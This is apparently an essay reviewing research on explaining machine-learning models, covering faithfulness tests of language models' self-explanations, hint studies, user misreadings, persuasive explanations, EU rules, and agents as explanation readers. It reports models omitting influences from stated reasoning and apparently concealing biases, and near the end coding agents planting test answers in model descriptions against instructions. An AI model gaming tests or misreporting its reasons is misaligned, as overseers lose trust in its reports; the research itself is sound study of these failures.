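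None of these involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition may be the most worrying, because an explanation that reveals something wrong with a model will often look strange. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of respondents resolved disagreements between explanations in their work by arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. That figure comes from only 14 people, of whom seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity to the model.

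In a more recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% said they had chosen an explanation method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47% because it was popular. Almost a quarter had either not checked whether the method was faithful or assumed that it was.

Schuster and Boge think agreement between explanation methods is valuable, but warn that every method may give the same wrong explanation. Before relying on agreement, they would require each method to be consistent across related cases. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different methods agree about them. This may spare practitioners some confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence that an explanation is correct when the model was trained to produce that agreement.

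### Prediction as the test

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that anyone who reads a faithful explanation should get better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. They use this idea to test language models' explanations of their own answers. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model is given the question, the answer and a slightly altered question, and guesses how the first model will answer the altered one, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers then ask the first model the altered question and check which guesses were right.

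The *simulatability gain* is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without. This measure is hard to compare across tasks, since a predictor that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide by the largest possible gain, which gives the *Normalized Simulatability Gain*:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

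If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79 with the explanation, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. This means that predictors made 30% fewer errors overall, even counting any new ones the explanation caused. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, which the two-line loan rule would allow for any reader who can do the arithmetic. An NSG of 0 means accuracy did not change, and a negative value means that predictors did better without the explanation.

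Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or whom a self-driving car should hit. For six datasets, the altered question came from another record in the same data that differed in at most two features. Earlier researchers had often edited inputs artificially, which can produce impossible cases. One such method, applied to the breast cancer data, produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. The driving dilemmas had no records to draw from, so Mayne and colleagues generated those pairs with a program.

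Five language models served as predictors. On average, they predicted better with explanations than without them for each of the 18 models explained. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows a selection of the results, and its last column covers cases in which all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
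|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Extra reasoning before the answer helped little. In the Qwen family, the explanations written for users were more predictive than the chains of thought, perhaps because the chains of thought were over five times as long and their relevant parts were harder to find.

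### What the gain consists of

To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher on NSG in all five families, even when the substitutes came from stronger models.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a sales department would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for no more than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. In the altered case, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted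 each model's answer in the altered case when they had that model's own explanation, but not when they had the other model's.

The evidence supports Mayne and colleagues' inference that models have some privileged knowledge of their own reasons, but the advantage is small. Explanations by other models had an NSG of 28 to 33%, compared with 30 to 36% for the models' own, so they recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Another capable model could supply most of what helped the predictors from the question and the answer.

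Part of the gain also came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict changes that didn't occur. When a model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12 to 20% of the time with one. Giving the predictors the rate at which the model changed its answer might also have prevented many of these mistakes. The two strongest predictors made the fewest of these mistakes and gained the least from explanations. Their accuracy figures imply an NSG of roughly a quarter, against roughly a third for the other three.

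### The explanations that misled every predictor

In one driving dilemma, a car with failed brakes can carry straight on into a barrier, which will kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to carry straight on. They gave much the same reason, that the number of deaths was equal and the car should not actively swerve into people. That reason applied just as well when the men and women changed places, so a reader who believed it would have predicted that both models would carry straight on again, but both chose to swerve.

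Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is slightly too strong, since the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway. Chance also plays a part, because each model answered each question only once and might have answered differently on another try. To estimate the effect of chance, the researchers questioned two models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for one and 91% for the other. The actual figures were about 35%, so most of the shortfall was not due to chance.

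Across the income data, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changes in race, sex or age did not. The models may have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task. Some individual cases, including the dilemma, might instead suggest that models hide their social biases. In another such case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married, and attributed this mainly to her executive job. It predicted a lower income for a divorced Black woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

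### Whether good predictions show faithfulness

In the lender example, the files record rent, which the rule ignores. A reader who believed an explanation that wrongly listed high rent as a point in an applicant's favor would still predict quite well, because rent tends to rise with income. She would go wrong on pairs of applicants with the same income and different rents, but real data may contain few of those. Mayne and colleagues use real records, which keeps the cases plausible but also keeps the correlations that let a reader predict well from a false explanation. Artificial edits could separate rent from income, but they would also create some impossible applicants.

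A faithful explanation can also fail to help its reader predict the model. Schuster and Boge note that the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which is too complex for anyone to understand. A reader given all the weights would predict no better than before. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. A low simulatability score may therefore reflect the reader's limits rather than an unfaithful explanation.

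A high NSG is good evidence that an explanation contains information about a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that it describes the process behind that behavior. Information about behavior may be enough for a loan officer who wants to know how the model will treat the next few applicants. An auditor may worry about situations that nobody can sample in advance, or about a model that has an incentive to misreport its reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to models with such an incentive. The difference would matter more if developers trained models to do well on the test, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), because a model might learn to give explanations that help predict its answers without describing how it reached them.

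The choice of altered questions greatly affects the result. For Qwen 3 32B, the NSG fell steadily as the two cases differed in more features, partly because distant cases test other knowledge. A model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, but to predict whether it will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, a reader would need to know what weight it assigns to the bill. The NSG also varied by subject. Averaged over models, it was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, two models that had scored about 35% overall scored 9.4% and 2.9%.

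An NSG is therefore specific to a particular combination of model, cases and readers. The range of 11 to 37% comes from one reasonable choice of cases, but other uses call for different cases. To check an explanation for the refused applicant, we would want cases altered in ways she could bring about. Someone looking for discrimination would want pairs of cases that differ in race or sex, even if the explanations did well on average over all cases.

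### Influences that explanations leave out

Other research is less favorable to self-explanations. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors answer B, and select the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. They know the hint influenced the model in these cases, so they can check whether its stated reasoning mentions the hint. Earlier researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

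In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9% of the cases it had influenced. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone else's opinion (53.9%). These rates depend on the method used to judge acknowledgment. In earlier work, Young used three automated methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

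A model's visible answer can leave out influences that its reasoning acknowledges. Using keywords, Young found acknowledgments of hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same experiment and finds that the two texts diverged in 55.4% of the cases where a hint influenced the model. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the highest acknowledgment rate in Young's study, the figure was 92.5%, so a user who saw only its answers would have little idea how often hints had influenced it.

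Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become uninformative as models learn to resist the hints. That may be true of the most advanced models, but hints still swayed Young's models in more than 10,000 runs. The two sets of results are also compatible. A hint test in effect compares a model's answers to one question with and without the hint, so it covers only the influence that the researchers planted. An explanation can omit that influence and still help a predictor anticipate the effect of ordinary changes to a patient's age or an employee's salary. A self-explanation that cites a factor is some evidence that the factor matters, but one that omits a factor is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

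### Using a source that sometimes misleads

Suppose that, in 100 predictions, an explanation prevents 15 errors and causes 6. Accuracy then rises from 0.70 to 0.79, as in the worked case. If all errors are equally bad, the reader should use the explanation, even though it will sometimes mislead her. She should ignore it if the errors it causes are more than two and a half times as bad as those it prevents. This could easily be so in a safety audit, where wrongly clearing a dangerous model may do far more harm than investigating a harmless one. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average like theirs may not be enough where people need worst-case guarantees.

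Consulting more than one predictor may not help, because when an explanation misleads all five, a majority vote only makes the wrong prediction look more secure. The model's reported confidence is slightly more useful. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when models' reported confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. The confident answers were not correct more often, so the ratings helped to show which explanations to believe but not which answers were correct.

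The best protection is to run the model again. Anyone who doubted that GPT-5.2 was following a principle about swerving could have swapped the men and women and asked it again. Developers and auditors with access to a model can treat its self-explanation as a list of claims to test, and add the factors it leaves out. The refused applicant cannot query the lender's model, so someone else would have to test the explanation before she relies on it.

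## The view that explanations must be fitted to the people who read them

An explanation that a test confirms is true of the model can still fail to tell the applicant what she wants to know. With the same model and the same refusal, the answer she needs depends on whom she compares herself with. Suppose her colleague also earns 30,000 but has never missed a payment, and got the loan. If she asks why the lender accepted the colleague but not her, the answer is her missed payment. Now suppose her neighbor has also missed a payment but earns 40,000. He scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 1 = 5 and gets the loan, so if she asks about him, the answer is her income.

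Researchers who hold this view argue that nobody can judge an explanation by looking at the model alone. Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, treat explainability as depending on the audience rather than as a property of the model. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) describes a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it explains anything. In the loan case, the developer might want to know why this applicant scored below average, and could learn this from a plot showing −2 for income and −3 for the missed payment. The regulator might want to know whether the lender would have accepted a man with the same record, which the plot doesn't show. Standards such as faithfulness and stability concern how an explanation relates to the model, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

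Sometimes the information people need to judge a model's advice isn't in the model. Ehsan and Riedl imagine a salesman who follows the advice of an AI pricing tool, which lists its main reasons, and loses the client because the price is too high. It would have helped him to know that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's advice, or that a director had sold the same product at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts. Ehsan and Riedl report that records of who did what, when and why helped people in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare judge how far to trust an AI system.

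### What people ask for

The best-known argument for this view is in Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He thought that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

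Miller's main finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another they had expected, which he calls the *foil*. In his example, a program that classifies pictures of small animals labels one as a spider, and the user asks why it is not a beetle. The program's answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. Miller's table shows that spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings, but one difference is enough to answer the question. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that such questions can be easier to answer than a plain "why", because the explainer needs to understand only the difference between the two cases, not every cause.

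This suggests a way to choose the reference for a feature attribution, which had no natural value in the loan example. The applicant chooses it when she says whom she is comparing herself with. If she names her neighbor, her income contributes −2 and her missed payment contributes 0. A standard notice goes out before she has asked anything, so its author has to guess the foil.

People also expect an explainer to pick out one or two causes of an event, even when it has many. Miller reviews evidence that this choice depends on factors such as how abnormal a cause is and whether anyone could control it.

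Miller's finding about probabilities is harder to reconcile with the decision-theoretic view. He argues that a statistic is an unsatisfying explanation unless a cause comes with it. Telling the applicant that many people like her have defaulted would not satisfy her unless the lender also said why they did. Hullman thinks the probability that a prediction is correct can be exactly what a reader needs. Both could be right, since the information that satisfies people may not improve their decisions.

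Finally, Miller describes explanation as a social exchange, in which the explainer considers what the listener already knows and the listener can ask for more. The user in his example asks how the program determined that the animal has eight legs, and the program highlights them on the picture. She then asks why the animal could not be an octopus and learns that the program can only classify arthropods, which she could not have learned from a list of feature scores.

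Most of this evidence is about how people explain things to each other. Miller expects it to apply to explanations from machines too, because people attribute human traits to machines. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) cites some supporting evidence from a design workshop, where many doctors said they would prefer alternative hypotheses to the feature scores in a diagnostic tool. But people who get the kind of explanation they want may still misunderstand the model.

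### Experts who misread their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied data scientists, who should have had an advantage in reading explanations. The researchers gave each of them a model that predicted whether a person had a high income, along with one of two explanation tools, SHAP or a generalized additive model. A generalized additive model is interpretable because it adds up a separate curve for each input, and people can look at each curve on its own. The researchers had planted problems of the kind that data scientists meet in their work. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which caused a spike in the predictions at 38.

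Eleven data scientists worked through the material while the researchers watched. They noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four people noticed the one with age. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike, said "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and then decided that it made sense. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

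Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to what the charts showed. But they were about as confident as the others that the explanations were reasonable, and about as willing to deploy the model. Two-thirds of all participants rated the model favorably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the charts for single predictions meant, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other kinds of chart.

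Participants who read the charts more accurately, and those with more experience of machine learning, gave lower ratings for deployment. This suggests the charts can help people who know how to read them. Participants also read the charts for the generalized additive model more accurately than those for SHAP. The survey may underestimate careful data scientists, since participants couldn't explore the data themselves and had nothing at stake in the deployment decision.

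### Fluent explanations and misplaced confidence

Explanations written as text can make people too confident, even though they have no axes to misread. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. They measured how often a person gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. It happened 59 to 60% of the time when people read the models' default explanations, and 75 to 78% of the time when the models' internal probabilities were used instead.

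In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in an answer after a long explanation than after a short one, and least confident when the model only stated how sure it was. But long explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the model's statement of how sure it was. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are now old. Explanations from newer models may be more informative, but readers probably still find length reassuring.

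Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most participants to check. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four correct and four incorrect. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The last column of the table is derived from the paper's accuracy figures.

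| What people saw with the question | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh, because both raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and of incorrect ones by only 2 to 5 points. Among people who saw no explanation, 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 41 to 44% in the other groups. With such small groups, differences of a few points may be due to chance. Even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

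One reason may be that readers check the conclusion more than the argument. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate errors, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's output. But explanations can also help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that people correctly answered 72.5% of questions from a law school admission test with a language model's explanations and 48.5% with its predictions alone.

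### Whether the system or the reading is at fault

These failures need different remedies, because a better chart would not fix a false explanation and a more faithful method would not help someone who misreads the chart. Bove and colleagues reviewed the literature and sorted failures into those that come from the system and those that arise when a user interprets a technically sound explanation. The examples from the loan case are invented.

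| Failure | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading: the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful | System | The lender cites the applicant's short time in her job, which the rule ignores |
| Contradictory: explanations, or parts of one, conflict | System | One method puts income first and another puts the missed payment first |
| Mismatched: the format does not suit the reader's need | User | She asks what to change and gets a list of scores |
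| Counterintuitive: the content conflicts with what the reader knows | User | A loan officer rejects a true explanation because customers with one missed payment have usually repaid him |
| Biased inference: the reader draws a conclusion that does not follow | User | She reads "income: 0" and decides that her income was irrelevant |

Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do it without users. This check is not enough, because the charts in the case of the spike at age 38 represented the model correctly and most of the data scientists still missed the problem. But when Kaur and colleagues rearranged the names, the explanations were false, and readers made the problem worse by not objecting.

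Other cases are harder to classify. If two similar applicants get very different explanations, the explanation method may be unstable, the model may really treat them differently, or the applicants may only seem similar to the reader. An apparent user failure can also be the lender's mistake, for example when an applicant asks what to change and the lender provides a list of scores.

### What the reader already knows

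Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that what a person can learn from an explanation depends on the intuitions about the task that they bring to it. They separate three things that a reader might want to know:

- the correct answer, such as whether the applicant would repay
- the model's prediction
- whether the prediction is wrong

Chen, Feng and colleagues prove that an explanation derived only from the model can help a reader with no relevant intuitions work out a prediction that is hidden from them. Once the reader has seen the prediction, the explanation cannot help them judge whether it is correct. The paper gives the example of an alien who knows no human language and receives a news article that a model has classified as sports. The explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this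 string of symbols with sports, but cannot tell whether that association is correct.

The ideal reader that Guo and colleagues describe gains nothing from such an explanation because she already knows everything it could tell her about the right decision, while the alien knows too little to use it. Explanations can help people in between, who know something about the task but need prompting to apply what they know. For example, a loan officer who sees that the model relied on a postcode may recall that it covers two very different neighborhoods.

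But intuitions can also be wrong. In one study of fake hotel reviews, a model treated the word "Chicago" as an important clue. The word was informative because paid writers had made up reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the neighborhood. Most people would think the name of a city irrelevant and distrust the prediction, so they would have to give up that first reaction to learn anything from the explanation.

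Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, with advice from a made-up model. For some participants, the researchers replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B", which removed most of their intuitions. These participants agreed with the model 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real labels.

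The researchers then looked at 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model made the prediction these people would expect, they agreed with it 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% if it highlighted age. When the model made the opposite prediction, they agreed only about a quarter of the time, whichever input the explanation highlighted. The explanation therefore affected agreement, but much less than the prediction did. Chen, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. It also measured agreement with a model rather than correct decisions.

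### Ways to prevent misreadings

*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing people two explanations that correct each other. It notes that lay people often take a counterfactual explanation to show which inputs mattered most. If the lender tells the applicant that 5,000 more in income would have got her the loan, she may conclude that income was the main problem. An attribution relative to the average applicant would correct this, since it assigns −2 to income and −3 to the missed payment. But the attribution alone might make her think the missed payment had ruled out the loan, when a raise would have been enough.

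Xuan and colleagues want the second explanation to contain something new, possibly at a different level of detail, without repeating much of the first. The two should also have enough in common for the reader to connect them. They express the balance as

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation, I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, and IG is what it adds. The best pair has a small overlap, but not zero. A set of decision rules and a counterfactual would overlap too much, because both describe which input values lead to which result. A counterfactual for one applicant and a ranking of inputs over all applicants would have too little in common. The formula is more of a guide than a measurement, since H has to be estimated from things like length and the number of features. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested the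 pairs on users.

Other remedies have some experimental support. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest incorrect answers, but they were no more accurate overall than people who saw the model's full reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that would output "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence was low. Their participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and became better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. They did not answer more questions correctly themselves, probably because few could find a better answer once they doubted the model's.

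A more ambitious idea is to make explanation a conversation. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study wanted to form a hypothesis, check it against the tool and have the tool follow up. In 2025, Been Kim and colleagues proposed *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model estimates what the user understands and uses that to teach the user about itself. This comes close to what Miller described. But they accept that the approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work, where the model might be deceptive. It is also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies change the explanation they get.

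Sometimes the reader lacks the concepts needed to understand a model. In *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, Ayonrinde (2025) argues that researchers who study the insides of networks have concentrated on faithfulness and neglected the person who has to understand the result. Ayonrinde suggests using a model's own representations to teach people new concepts, either before they see an explanation or through Socratic dialogue. The closest thing to a test of this may be when researchers taught grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero. The grandmasters were already among the best chess players in the world, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a loan applicant.

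### When a fitted explanation becomes persuasion

Someone who knows what a reader believes and wants can use that knowledge to convince her instead of informing her. For example, a lender could compare a rejected applicant with whichever other applicant makes the refusal look most reasonable, and every number would still be correct. Bove and colleagues warn that when several faithful explanations are available, a company can choose the one that serves its own interests.

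In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with advice from GPT-4o. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive styles may have made people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

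Defenders of fitted explanations can reply that this is the wrong kind of fitting. Marusich and colleagues adjusted the tone to make people agree, whereas Miller wants the explainer to answer the person's question. A lender could answer that question and still be required to describe the model faithfully. *Explanation for Whom?* goes further and rejects separate explanations for separate audiences. It proposes a single record of each decision that gives a labeled answer to each of several legitimate questions and keeps any conflicts between the answers visible, so the developer and the regulator would at least see what the other had been told.

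The reply works only if someone other than the lender can choose the question. Any short explanation leaves things out, and even an honest explainer may leave out what is inconvenient. If the applicant can name the person she wants to be compared with, or ask about a factor the lender did not mention, the lender can steer her less easily.

Researchers also need to test whether explanations help people predict the model or catch its mistakes. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of user studies in which the questionnaires mainly covered transparency, usefulness, usability, satisfaction and trust. A persuasive explanation could score well on all of these, but a test of prediction or error detection would be harder to pass.

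### The people a model judges

The applicant has the least power to choose the question, but European law gives her some help. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the case about the €10 phone contract, that this means the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly enough for the person to check her data and contest the decision. A detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

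Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right against organizations that use AI systems. Someone can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess creditworthiness, but applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending. This would also affect Article 86 in practice, because the postponed rules include those that define which systems are high-risk.

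Even the kind of explanation the Court suggested, which is close to a counterfactual, could be intelligible to the applicant and still mislead her. If she hears that she needed 5,000 more in income, she may never ask about the missed payment, even if the lender recorded it by mistake, which would be her best reason to contest the decision.

Nobody knows how common this is, because studies of explanations rarely involve people in her position. Kaur and colleagues recruited data scientists. Steyvers and colleagues, Palod and colleagues, and Chen, Feng and colleagues recruited people online to judge exam questions, trivia or strangers' incomes. A better study would give different explanations to people a lender has just refused, then test whether they can find a wrong entry in their file, predict how changing their application would affect the result, and decide whether an appeal is worthwhile.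 Neither the Court's judgment nor Article 86 requires lenders to check whether applicants can do these things.

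## The view that the main readers of explanations will be machines

Nearly all studies of readers have tested people looking at charts or text, but increasingly the first reader is a program. A lender can ask a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software on its own, to fit a credit model, find out what drives its scores and write up the findings. Other agents help to examine neural networks. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes several months of using agents in the company's interpretability research. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the National University of Singapore, argue for tools made for agents, because agents still depend on tools made for people, with plots and interactive displays that software may struggle to parse.

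Even if agents could read charts well, there would be other reasons to expect machines to be the main readers of explanations. One is volume. Some newer tools for looking inside a language model produce about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to describe its state at a single token. At that rate, a complete account of a 10,000-token conversation would run to 5 million tokens. Nobody would read that, but agents can search, cluster and summarize it, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Another reason is that explanations are easier to test on machines. Researchers have to recruit people to find out whether a chart works, but they can try a new format on a language model thousands of times and keep whatever it reads best.

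### What an automated reader could do with an explanation

Suppose an agent runs the lender's credit checks with the rule from the loan example. It could use explanations in at least five ways.

If two models predict repayment equally well, but one relies on income and missed payments and the other on postcodes, the agent could use their coefficients to choose the one the lender would find easier to defend.

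A machine could use an explanation to check a prediction. If a clerk enters an income as 30,000 instead of 3, the applicant with one missed payment scores 59,997. An attribution would assign almost all of that score to income, which would suggest a typing error.

An agent could use an explanation to decide when to defer to a person. For example, when a refusal depends entirely on a missed payment that the applicant disputes, the agent could send the file to a loan officer.

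A machine reading the explanations could find a fault in the system. Suppose that missed payments lower the scores of several hundred applicants by 297 points each. Since the scoring rule takes off 3 points for each missed payment, these applicants' files must record 99 of them, perhaps because an old database used 99 to mean "unknown".

Finally, it could report to people. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system for the energy sector in which a language model writes explanations for users. The model gets a ranked list of the most important inputs, the direction of each one's effect, and scores for how faithful and stable the explanation is. This list replaces pictures of SHAP and LIME plots. A model with such a list should be less likely to tell the refused applicant about the amount she requested,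 which the rule ignores.

This job is different from asking a language model to come up with reasons itself. In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), a language model uses a summary of a shopper's behavior to pick reasons why the shopper might buy a product again, without access to the model that ranks the products. Its reasons may be sensible, but they are about the shopper, not the ranking model. Agents that explain models seem to have been rare until recently. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) found that agents with any ability to explain mostly explored data and told stories around charts.

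### A search for models that a language model can read

The search in *Agentic-imodels* starts from a short Python program that fits a model to a table of data, makes predictions, and prints a description of the fitted model. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, rewrites this program, and each new version is scored on accuracy and readability. The accuracy score is the program's average error rank against other models across 65 datasets, scaled from 0 to 1, where lower is better. For the readability score, a second language model, usually GPT-4o, sees only the printed description and answers questions about how the fitted model behaves. The agent records both scores and tries another idea, typically repeating this 50 to 200 times. The researchers instruct the agent to invent new kinds of model instead of adjusting known ones, and never to stop and ask a person whether to continue.

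The readability score is the share of tests that the second model passes. There are 200 tests in six groups:

| Group | Tests | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Which input matters most? |
| Point simulation | 43 | What does the model predict for this case? |
| Sensitivity | 32 | How much does the prediction change if this input rises by 1? |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | What value of this input would give a certain prediction? |
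| Structure | 28 | Could someone compute the prediction in ten steps or fewer? |
| Complex functions | 37 | What does the model predict when inputs interact or have thresholds? |

The agent could use 43 of these during the search, and the researchers held back the other 157 to check the results.

Each test uses a small artificial dataset. In one example, the outcome is 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus some noise, and a third input, x₂, has no effect. Ridge regression, a linear method that keeps coefficients small, fits these data and prints

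y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

A reader can predict the output for x₀ = 2, with the other inputs at 0, by calculating 2.98 × 2 + 0.01 = 5.97. GPT-4o passed three of the four tests shown for this model. It failed the inverse test, in which the reader must find the value of x₀ that would produce a target output. The equation contains enough information to do this. For a target of 8.95, with the other inputs at 0, a reader subtracts 0.01 and divides by 2.98 to get 3. Singh and colleagues note that a decision tree would make this easier because it lists its predictions at the ends of its branches. Across all the models in the study, readers correctly named the most important input 97% of the time but passed the inverse test only 25% of the time.

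Nine runs of the search produced 467 working models, which the researchers compared with 16 existing methods. The most accurate existing method was TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, with an accuracy rank of 0.16 but a readability of only 0.17. Ordinary linear regression was the most readable of the 16, at 0.69, but was much less accurate. One evolved model, HingeEBM, had a readability of 0.71 and was nearly as accurate as TabPFN, with a rank of 0.19.

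Some of the other evolved models did much better on the 43 development tests than on the held-out ones. When the researchers inspected these models, they often found answers to the development tests in the printed descriptions, even though the agent's instructions had forbidden putting them there. HingeEBM's scores come from the held-out tests, so they don't have this problem, but they have a different one.

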